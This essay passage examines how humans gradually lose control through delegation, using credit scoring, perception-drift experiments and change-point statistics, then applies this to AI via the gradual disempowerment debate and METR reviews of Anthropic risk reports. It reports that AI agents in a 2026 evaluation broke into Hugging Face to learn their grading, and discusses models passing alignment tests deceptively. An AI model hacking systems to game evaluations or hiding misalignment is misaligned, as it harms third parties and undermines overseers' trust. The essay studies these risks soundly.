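| 70% of cases | 25% of disagreements | Impossible, since she would follow it in at least 90% |
| 95% of cases | 87.5% of disagreements | 50% of disagreements |
| 99.9% of cases | 99.75% of disagreements | 99% of disagreements |

If a loan officer's decisions match the score's recommendations 99.9% of the time, she almost certainly isn't the one deciding, unless she would have made nearly all the same decisions without the score. A 95% match is little evidence by itself. If she would have agreed in those cases anyway, she never defers to the score. A regulator could find out how often officers defer by having them decide a sample of applications before they see the scores.

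Without such a check, a lender could get below any fixed percentage by approving some low scorers at random. It would follow the score less often, but no person would be judging the applications. The Court's vaguer phrase is harder to evade, but it also leaves an honest lender less sure whether it is complying.

A bank with an override rate of 5% would have met the American examiners' informal limit of 10%, but under the European ruling it could still count as drawing strongly on the score. The examiners worried about officers who overrode the score too often, while the ruling applies when they hardly ever do. Both concerns are reasonable, because overrides can reflect careful judgement or favouritism.

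### Explanations and the rules at the end of 2026

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of how the scoring company actually used their data to reach the result. Telling someone how far different data would have changed the outcome may be enough, as with "you would have passed without the missed payment", but handing over a complicated formula is not. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

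Newer European legislation depends less on whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of their data. This right applies whether the lender follows the score 70% or 99.9% of the time. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and requires that human overseers be able to disregard a system's output. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

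American federal law has no general rule against fully automated credit decisions. A lender that refuses someone must give the specific reasons, and if it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors behind it. California's regulations on automated decision-making, which businesses using it must follow from January 2027, go further. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, including in lending. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This comes close to a test of whether she has real authority, but the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold.

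### Whose control

Lenders do well on the four tests. They may override a score, move the cut-off or buy a different scorecard. They can see which borrowers default, although a faulty scorecard may approve bad loans for months before the defaults show up. They have time to look at any single application. Going back to human judgement would mean hiring and training many more officers, and a mortgage lender that sells its loans would also have to satisfy the buyers. Scoring took control away from branch loan officers but has probably increased head offices' control, because head offices can now change lending in every branch by moving one number.

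Many applicants could once argue their case to someone with the power to say yes, though they never had the right to overrule a lender. A right to human review restores that chance only if the reviewer is willing to depart from the score. Europeans can now find out more about the reasons for a lender's decision, though usually only after it has refused them. People in the United States can hardly opt out of scoring because, as Poon observes, a person without a score is practically invisible to lenders and can't get basic credit.

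The public, through its legislature, can forbid lenders to use a particular fact or to rely on scores at all. Finding out how scoring affects different groups is harder. American law generally bars lenders from recording race on non-mortgage credit applications, so the Federal Reserve's staff had to combine credit records with Social Security data, which nobody had done before on a national scale. Their report came out 49 years after the first commercial scorecard. They concluded that scoring had probably made credit cheaper and easier to get, but they found little direct evidence of its effect, partly because lenders had widely adopted it decades earlier.

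## Whether people notice a gradual loss while it is happening

In several of these cases, a careful observer could have found the borderline zone from facts available at the time. A lender could have counted how often its officers overrode the score, and anyone who followed the news knew who set British interest rates in 1995 and in 1997. But people may not look, or may look and see nothing unusual. A thirty-year experiment on a parliament would be hard to run, so the closest evidence comes from short psychology experiments and from how people react to a warming climate.

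### Standards that drift

People tend to judge each case against the cases they have seen lately. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested this on Harvard students in seven experiments, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout, while for the others that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

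| Variation | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenters warned that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | Same drift |
| They told some students to stay consistent, and offered some of those a $10 bonus for it | 91 | Same drift |
| Blue dots became rarer either gradually or all at once | 37 | Same drift either way |
| Blue dots became more common, rising from 6% to 50% | 22 | Students called fewer dots blue |
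| Threatening faces became rarer | 48 | Students called more neutral faces threatening |
| Unethical research proposals became rarer, falling from 33% to 4% | 84 | Students rejected more ambiguous proposals |

The experiment in which blue dots became more common most resembles the gradual spread of delegation. If a manager's standard for "losing control" shifts as the students' standard for blue did, the hundredth automated decision will seem to her less of a loss than the tenth. As decisions made by people become rare, she may also start to count pressing a button to accept the computer's result as a human decision. Both errors would make the loss look smaller than it is, but Levari and colleagues tested neither.

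The students' standard for calling a dot blue drifted about as much when blue dots became rare suddenly as when they became rare gradually. This is some evidence against the popular idea that people miss a change only because it is slow, but with 37 students, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

The drift can also go the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching images for a target are usually more likely to miss it when targets are rare. If delegation worked like that, people would become more alert as automated decisions spread. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), the direction can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. Levari's students got no such feedback. A minister is probably in the same position, since nobody tells her each day whether she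 was still in control.

### A short memory for what is normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured the decline from there, so nobody saw the whole loss. Something similar could easily have happened in the Dutch student grants office. An official who joined in 1982 would have found it normal to press a button, and only her older colleagues would have remembered judging a student by his car.

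The baseline can shift much faster than a generation. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion tweets that people in the United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets about weather in each county and week, and compared the counts with local temperatures since 1981. People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and season. But after about five years of the same unusual cold, people no longer commented more than usual. Their idea of normal seemed to come from the weather of two to eight years earlier.

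A baseline that moves like this can hide a steady change indefinitely. Suppose the organisation with 1,000 decisions hands 20 of them to a machine every year, and its staff compare the present with the average of two to eight years ago. They will always find that the machine makes about 100 more decisions than "normal", whether in year 10, when it makes 200, or in year 45, when it makes 900.

People stopped remarking on the weather even though they hadn't gotten used to it. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather, and found that unusual cold and humid heat still made them more negative after five to ten years. So a drop in complaints about automated decisions would be poor evidence that people have stopped minding them. But tweets show only what people think is worth mentioning. Someone who never tweets about the heat might still describe the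 change accurately if asked.

Striking events can make people notice a gradual change. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* used 1,605 survey responses about the American summer of 2022 and found that people who had lived through more record-breaking hot days rated the heat as worse than in earlier years. The effect was small, at less than a hundredth of a point per record day on a five-point scale. The flash crash was a much bigger shock, and regulators changed their rules after it, but many gradual transfers never produce a shock like that.

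### Why the date looks obvious afterwards

For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (first published in 1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who weren't told how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those who weren't told the ending. Fischhoff used four stories with several groups, and in all 24 comparisons people rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

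He then asked 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, which reduced the effect only to 9.2 points. Another 94 students had to guess what students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were off by 8.7 points. A historian who asks what people could have seen in 1935 or 1979 faces much the same task as those 94 students.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts looked important. One fact was that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated its importance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among those who had read no outcome. Similarly, the 1935 ruling on the FTC may look like a turning point partly because historians know how many independent agencies followed.

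The strength of this bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12 when they combined all the comparisons. But a different kind of task, closer to dating a gradual change, also provides evidence of the bias. In *We Saw It All Along* (2004), children and adults watched blurred pictures of everyday objects slowly become clear. Those who already knew what the object was overestimated how early someone of their own age would recognise it.

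Historians' agreement on a date is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have recognised it at the time. Documents written before the outcome are better evidence than either that agreement or people's memories. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they remembered giving higher chances than they really had to the events they thought had happened. The British Treasury officials' written warning of 1985 is thus stronger evidence than a retired official's recollection that he had always been worried about the pound. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) adds that underestimating how much one has to learn is a form of overconfidence. People who think they would have seen an earlier transfer of control coming may not prepare for another.

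### Finding a break in a record

Written figures stay the same even if their readers' views gradually shift, so a statistician can use them to look for the date of a change. Suppose a lender's staff override the computer in 10, 11, 9, 10, 6, 5 and 7 of every 100 cases in seven successive years. For each possible date, the statistician calculates the average before it and the average after it. She then squares the difference between each year's figure and the average for its period, and adds up the results. The smaller the total, the better that date fits.

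| Break after year | Total squared distance |
|---|---|
| No break | 31.4 |
| 1 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 16.8 |
| 6 | 29.5 |

A break after year 4 fits by far the best. She still has to check that the improvement is larger than chance would produce, because the best of six attempts will nearly always fit better than no break.

If control fades gradually, she needs trends instead of levels. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) uses two straight lines that meet at the break. Up to year *T* the line is *α* + *βt*, and after it the line is

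*α* + *βt* + *δ*(*t* − *T*).

The slope changes from *β* to *β* + *δ*, but the level doesn't jump. The statistician tries different values of *T* as before and reports a range of plausible dates around the best one.

A gradual change takes longer to detect than a sudden one because it starts small. Suppose the officials in each of two offices reject about 100 of a computer's recommendations a year, and chance typically moves that number up or down by 10. In one office the average drops by 20 at once, while in the other it falls by 2 a year and takes ten years to drop as far. The table shows the real change divided by the typical error in estimating it, for an observer who already knows the old average and when the change began.

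| Years of data after the change began | Sudden drop of 20 | Fall of 2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

If the observer wants a ratio of at least 3 before raising the alarm, she needs three years of data for the sudden drop and nine for the gradual one. After nine years, the second office has lost 18 of the 20. She would need even longer if she didn't know the starting date.

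More data help to date a change only up to a point. *Generalized Laplace Inference in Multiple Change-Points Models* (2018) explains that as a series gets longer, the estimated date of a break stays within a limited distance of the true one but doesn't settle on it. Figures from twenty years later are little help in deciding between two neighbouring years. *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models* (2026) points out that nobody can tell a sudden jump from a quick slide if the whole change happens between two readings. The shop owner who sees only a yearly summary couldn't say whether her manager took over the ordering in one week in March or bit by bit over the year.

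Climate scientists have far better records than most institutions, yet they still struggle to tell when the rate of warming has changed. Everyone in this debate agrees that the planet is warming. But Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, examined four temperature records from 1850 to 2023 and could not establish that warming had sped up since the 1970s. The rate would have had to rise by at least 55% for them to detect it. In 2026 Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf concluded that warming had sped up significantly (discussed in RealClimate, 2026). Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reported that Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, was still less sure. Experts were still arguing about the change some twelve years after it may have begun.

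### A lake that freezes or doesn't

Most people judge a graph by eye, and what they see depends on how it is drawn. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen each year. The two graphs had equally strong trends, but people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference with real data from five lakes.

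Their next experiment, with 398 people, suggests a reason. The data contained no sudden change, yet 73% of those who saw the lake record thought they saw one, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year it happened. People can therefore agree on the date of a sudden change that didn't occur, which is another reason to be careful with agreed dates.

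A bank could use the effect by reporting whether any officer overrode the score in a given month, instead of the percentage of scores overridden. More people would probably notice the change. They would also be more likely to see a decisive month where there was none, so the bank should keep the percentages as well.

### The people who warned early

Some people noticed the loss of control while it was happening. Between the wars, Lord Hewart and the Brownlow Committee objected to the growing power of officials. In 1985, British Treasury officials doubted that intervention could hold the pound, and in 2009, witnesses warned senators about fast trading. They were right about the direction but much less exact about the timing. The Treasury officials gave their warning seven years before Black Wednesday and the witnesses six months before the flash crash, and neither group said when the trouble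 would come. The witnesses were also partly wrong about the cause. The traders among them worried most about customers whose orders skipped a broker's checks, but regulators later explained the crash differently.

Critics of the same change often disagree about when it happened. The Brownlow Committee complained about agencies that Congress had been creating since 1887, while Justice Gorsuch puts much of the blame on the 1935 ruling.

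Some of the alarms were false, or at least premature. Hewart feared that civil servants would escape the courts, but from the 1960s English judges greatly extended their review of ministers' decisions. A claim in 1979 that the FTC was beyond Congress's control would have looked wrong within a year. Hewart's defenders could answer that warnings like his helped bring about the correction, which is hard to disprove.

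False alarms make accurate warnings less useful. Suppose 10 out of 100 delegations end in a real loss of oversight, and critics warn about 8 of those 10 but also about 30 of the other 90. Only 8 of their 38 warnings, about one in five, are right. A legislature that ignored all 38 would be right 30 times, but it would miss every real loss. Historians can easily think critics were more accurate than they were, because they look for warnings after something has gone wrong.

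### What the experiments leave out

The students in Levari's study worked alone, saw each dot for half a second and couldn't look back at their earlier answers. But an institution can write down its standard, keep old cases and pay someone to compare them with new ones. Levari and colleagues made this kind of comparison between each student's first 200 answers and last 200. A bank could mix ten-year-old files into its loan officers' work and check whether they now defer to the score where officers once overrode it.

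The experiments are therefore better evidence about a single official than about a well-run agency. They can't show how often agencies keep such records, or whether anyone with the power to act reads them. In 2009 the SEC had a staff to watch the stock market but no combined record of orders.

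## Does the history carry over to AI?

The history of delegation invites two opposite conclusions about AI. A pessimist might argue as follows.

1. Past transfers of control were gradual.
2. Nobody could have named the point at which people lost control.
3. The transfer of control to AI will be similar.
4. Therefore, nobody can name a line for AI.

An optimist can start from the same place.

1. Past transfers of control were gradual.
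2. People kept enough control, or regained it.
3. The transfer of control to AI will be similar.
4. Therefore, AI needs no line.

The first premise is true of most cases but not all. The Bank of England's power over interest rates and the automation of Dutch speeding fines both began on exact dates. A government could also hand a decision to AI by statute, and that transfer would have an exact date too.

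The pessimist's second premise is true only if "the point" means a single decisive step, and nobody can expect that from a word as vague as "control". For British interest rates and for small trades on the New York Stock Exchange, the borderline period lasted only a few years, and people could have recognised it at the time. Nobody has managed to date Congress's loss of control over the FTC, which seems to support the premise better, but the reason may be that Congress never lost control.

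The optimist's second premise doesn't specify whose control it means. Congress, stock market regulators and the head offices of banks kept or regained much of their control, but floor specialists, branch loan officers and loan applicants mostly didn't. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. People often kept control because they had drawn a line beforehand, such as the rule that halts American share trading after a 7% fall, so these successes are a poor argument for doing without lines.

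Five kinds of delegation are also a small sample. Even if all five had ended well, Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the outset, would give the next one a (5 + 1) / (5 + 2) chance of ending well, or about 86%. A one-in-seven chance of losing control for good would still be worth preparing for. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) warns against survivorship bias, since societies have so far often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but this does not guarantee that they will do so with AI.

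Even this calculation treats AI as one more case of the same kind, which is the premise that both arguments need most.

### Institutions that need people

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which gives a reason to doubt that AI resembles earlier delegates. They think states, companies and other institutions serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, protesting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders, so they have to keep those people alive and reasonably willing to cooperate. AI could gradually remove this dependence.

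1. A company replaces workers with AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow.
2. Wages shrink, and the government comes to rely on taxes from companies that run on AI.
3. The government also replaces officials, police and soldiers, so it needs fewer people to cooperate with its orders.
4. People can still vote and complain, but institutions lose less by ignoring them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens' work. Such a government has less reason to bargain with its citizens or to invest in their education and health.

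To see why the source of revenue matters, suppose a government takes in $100 billion a year and would gain $10 billion from a policy that most people oppose. If it adopts the policy, people strike, and its revenue from taxes on work falls by 30%.

| Share of revenue from taxes on work | Cost of the strike to the government | Net result of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $24 billion | Loses $14 billion |
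| 50% | $15 billion | Loses $5 billion |
| 30% | $9 billion | Gains $1 billion |
| 5% | $1.5 billion | Gains $8.5 billion |

The strike stops being a deterrent when the share falls below a third, even though the constitution and the right to strike are the same in every row. The example leaves out elections, which might stop the policy at any share, but elections also depend on officials and police respecting the result.

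The evidence on rentier states is mixed. In *Do Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which covered 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Michael Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. So a country with strong institutions may be able to live on income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work and stay democratic. But even the richest oil state has needed human officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order, and a state that ran on AI might not need them.

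If Kulveit and colleagues are right, both arguments from history are weaker. In the earlier cases, the delegate still needed people. The FTC needed money from Congress, for example, and exchanges needed customers. This is partly why principals could regain control, so the optimist can't assume they will do it again. The pessimist's argument is weaker because dependence on people can be measured. The share of tax revenue that comes from work and the number of human soldiers are much easier to track than Congress's influence over the FTC. Neither figure measures control itself, but a steep fall in both would be a reason for alarm.

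Such figures could also mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work reflects people's values less well, important work could drift from those values while humans are still doing it. The figures would miss this change, because an official who signs whatever her AI assistant drafts is still counted as an official.

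### Faster, broader and possibly with goals of its own

The most obvious other difference is speed. Credit scoring took 37 years to get from the first commercial scorecards to Freddie Mac's mortgage system, which left time for laws and lawsuits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities AI needs to speed up AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. If a society takes five years to notice and correct a harmful delegation, it can catch a forty-year change an eighth of the way through, but a four-year change will be over before the correction is made.

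A technology can improve fast and still spread slowly. Jedlička expects AI to advance at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ so much. A country that adopts AI late could learn from the mistakes of one that adopted it early, if it can wait without serious harm. Algorithmic trading also shows that people can at least partly control something much faster than themselves by setting limits in advance.

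AI is also more general than earlier delegates. A scorecard can't set interest rates. When computers replaced the specialists on the trading floor, people still supervised the computers, wrote the rules and judged court cases. AI might do all of those jobs, including supervising other AI.

For now, AI agents are often too unreliable to be given control. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, contrasts them with Waymo's driverless taxis, which by June 2026 had covered over 270 million miles with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Waymo took more than a decade to become this safe, starting with new, straight roads in sunny suburbs. AI agents reached the public with great abilities but poor reliability. Skorburg thinks this unreliability protects people from a sudden takeover, but he doesn't expect it to last. He expects people to make AI reliable mostly by rebuilding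 human work around it. That prospect worries him more than a rebellion, and it is very close to gradual disempowerment.

An AI system may also pursue goals that nobody gave it. Officials and companies have their own aims too, but a credit score does not. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see this mainly as a security failure that known methods would have prevented. They may be right, but lenders have never had to guard against a credit score acting this way. Still, the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment concerns passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising oversight without any AI system seeking power or working against them.

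The last difference is that AI could change the economy, the state and culture at the same time. In the earlier cases, somebody outside could usually step in. Congress cut off the FTC's money, and regulators rewrote the rules after the flash crash. If companies, governments and public opinion all come to rely on AI together, there may be nobody outside to step in. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the most important of the three, because culture forms the values that people use to govern the economy and the state. On this account, a distorted culture leads to bad politics, then bad regulation, then faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further.

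The paper goes too far in offering social media as proof that the process has begun. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. The change had no significant effect on how polarised those users were. But three months is short, and the experiment couldn't measure what the algorithms had already done to everyone else.

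Links between the three systems could also work in people's favour. In his 2025 post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* and the discussion below it, Tom Davidson asks why the systems wouldn't keep one another serving people, since they start out doing so fairly well. A rich population, for example, could pay for the culture it wants and vote for a government that protects its wealth. The hypothesis requires an initial change that outweighs this effect, most likely the loss of human wages.

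### Handing over to AI that does what people want

Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. An aligned AI system, roughly one that reliably acts on people's wishes and interests, might handle difficult problems better than they would, and so increase their effective control over events. He thinks refusing to hand over control could then be a grave mistake.

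He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own companies, land and shares, and that aligned AI can invest on their behalf. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power, and a strong reason to cooperate to prevent it. He therefore expects, if anything, extreme concentration of power among humans. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either such concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

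Kulveit replied by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, the officials in charge may end up approving whatever those systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. Kulveit also doubted that formal authority would continue to bring real authority. British officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in setting the duties and could spend the money. The present king's tax office descends from theirs, but he doesn't set the duties or decide how the money is spent. People who own shares in an AI economy might end up in a similar position, especially since their ownership would depend on a state willing to enforce it.

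A reader objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way politely because they knew what had happened to those two and to Louis XVI of France. On this reading, the history of monarchy resembles a violent AI takeover more than a gradual one. This is a good objection to using kings as an example of painless decline, but the British royal veto lapsed after 1708 without another civil war. Force may therefore be needed to break a ruler's power but not to erode what remains of it.

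The example of central banks partly supports Davidson, since a government can get more of what it wants by giving up control of interest rates. But Parliament kept the right to set the goal and can see whether the Bank meets it. Handing over control to aligned AI would be similar only if people could check that the AI was aligned and stayed that way. Davidson describes how this might fail. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths, and eventually even the companies' owners have no honest adviser. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely.

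His alternative is also less reassuring than it sounds, because humanity would avoid total disempowerment even if a few hundred people kept control and the other eight billion lost it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its scale of human influence doesn't specify how that influence is distributed among people.

### Whether people would resist

A slow loss of control leaves time to respond. Davidson argues that people will understand the problem much better once it starts, and can use AI to help solve it, so most of the work can wait. A coup or a sudden takeover would not allow that delay.

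Jedlička goes further and thinks a smooth decline is unlikely, because gradual scenarios describe how each loss of influence leads to another but largely ignore resistance, such as strikes, new laws and revolts. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". In that case, predicting disempowerment might help to prevent it.

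Recent events give him some support. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were bad at hiding their tracks, and that the public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small. But they admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. People who plan to deal with problems as they arise could make both mistakes.

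The historical cases suggest that people respond more readily to shocks than to slow change. The flash crash led to new rules, while credit scoring spread for decades without a comparable reaction. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* imagines this pattern continuing in a future set around 2049. The government provides emergency relief whenever an industry that serves people visibly collapses, while people's economic role continues to shrink slowly. Elections still take place, and representatives approve what the algorithms recommend. The scenario illustrates the problem but does not show how likely it is.

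Resistance also depends on the people resisting being needed. The machine-breakers had little lasting success even though their employers still relied on human labour. A strike hurts a factory only if the factory can't run without the strikers, and revolutions have often succeeded because soldiers would not fire on the crowd. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-equipped security forces could suppress a revolt. Jedlička thinks they give conflict too little attention, but he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. That delay could decide the outcome. In the example of the government and the strike, people can make the government back down as long as more than a third of its revenue comes from their work. If they wait until their loss of influence is obvious, that share may already be too small.

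### Whether humanity ever had control

Some people think humanity has no control to lose. No assembly ever voted to adopt farming or fossil fuels. Groups that adopted them grew stronger than groups that didn't, so what looks like a choice in hindsight may have been the result of competition. *Are We Losing Control?* asks whether the "we" in its title means all 7.8 billion people. If it does, they may well never have had control, since so many people have hardly ever set a shared goal.

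This is a fair objection to talking about humanity as a single principal. It doesn't apply to Parliament or a bank, which do set goals and often reach them. People can also lose influence that falls short of control. A coal miner in 1900 had no say over the course of industrialisation, but the country needed coal, so miners who stopped work together could win better pay. If the country had stopped needing miners, they would have lost that bargaining power, which mattered even though they never controlled the economy.

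### Safety that depends on weakness

In most of the historical cases, laws or contracts limited what the delegate could do, and they would have limited a central banker equally regardless of ability. With AI, people currently depend a good deal on the systems being too weak to cause a catastrophe.

The clearest evidence comes from METR, which tests AI systems and reviews developers' safety claims. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought it unlikely that Claude Opus 4 had dangerous goals that nobody had detected, partly because of its "limited capabilities". A year later, Anthropic's argument about misaligned models in its *Risk Report* (2026) began with the claim that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The company listed as one weakness of its case that they might be better at this than it believed.

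In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, which if anything makes the criticism more credible.

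Other researchers have similar doubts about safeguards. Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*) that AI companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally. Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned in training to pass such tests.

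People who rely on AI's weakness to keep it under control have to keep measuring its abilities, and Kinniment and colleagues found that this is getting harder. The optimist's argument from history therefore rests on a form of control that may not last. People could still restrain AI systems in 2026, but that is poor evidence that they will be able to restrain later ones.

Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, and its reviewers could not say for certain whether they had, even after seeing extensive private data.

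## Choosing a line when no step is the decisive one

The trouble with Anthropic's warning threshold suggests that a line has to be usable as well as early. Choosing one is hard because, at every possible stopping point, one more step looks harmless and brings some benefit.

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990, reprinted 1994), the philosopher Warren Quinn describes a man who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week he has a reason to take the money. But the high settings are so painful that he would give up his fortune to return to 0.

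Quinn argues that the man should choose an acceptable stopping point before he starts and keep to it. He can choose sensibly because each week he may try other settings before the dial returns to where it was. But if he has chosen 300, then when he gets there, 301 will feel the same and pay $10,000 more, and according to the usual theory of rational choice he should take the setting he prefers.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Tenenbaum and Raffman explain why he may refuse. They compare his goal of a life without serious pain to the goal of writing a book. A writer who reads one more newspaper article will still finish her book, but if she always reads one more, she won't. Her goal requires enough hours of work overall, but no particular hour. It also permits her to work when she would rather read. Similarly, the man has to stop at an acceptable setting, but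 many would do, and he may turn down $10,000 at any of them.

One objection is that some of the steps must be bad bargains. If the man would pay more than $10 million to undo all 1,000 steps, the pain costs him more than $10,000 a step on average. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer with the example of Barry, whose bad back causes him the same amount of pain. Someone offers him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse. It seems reasonable for Barry to accept, so the step itself can't be the mistake. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), replies that their argument doesn't extend to most vague goals and fails even for the self-torturer. If Elson is right, the usual theory of rational choice may survive, but the man still has to pick a setting.

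### From the dial to the ministry

A minister who followed Quinn's advice would cap the number of automated decisions before signing the first software contract, for example at 300 of her ministry's 1,000. If an official later asked what was wrong with automating the 301st, she could answer, following Tenenbaum and Raffman, that nothing is wrong with it, but that she may still refuse because the ministry would lose its oversight through a long series of such approvals.

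But she can't tell from their account when she has to refuse. They contrast vague goals with the goal of buying milk on a walk home past seven shops. Someone who has passed six of them without buying any must stop at the seventh. A vague goal has no such last chance, so a minister who accepts that she must stop somewhere can put it off every time without making any identifiable mistake. If she fixes a number in advance, she has a definite point at which she must stop.

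Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a self-torturer with amnesia, who blames his pain on an injury and thinks each offer is the only one. He seems reasonable each time he accepts, even though he ends up in agony. A ministry that gets a new minister every two years is in a similar position, unless it keeps a record of the earlier steps and expects more of them.

The comparison is too gloomy in one way, since a ministry can often take back decisions it has handed over, while the self-torturer can't turn down the dial. But the self-torturer gets both the money and the pain, whereas one department in a ministry may get the savings while the public loses the oversight.

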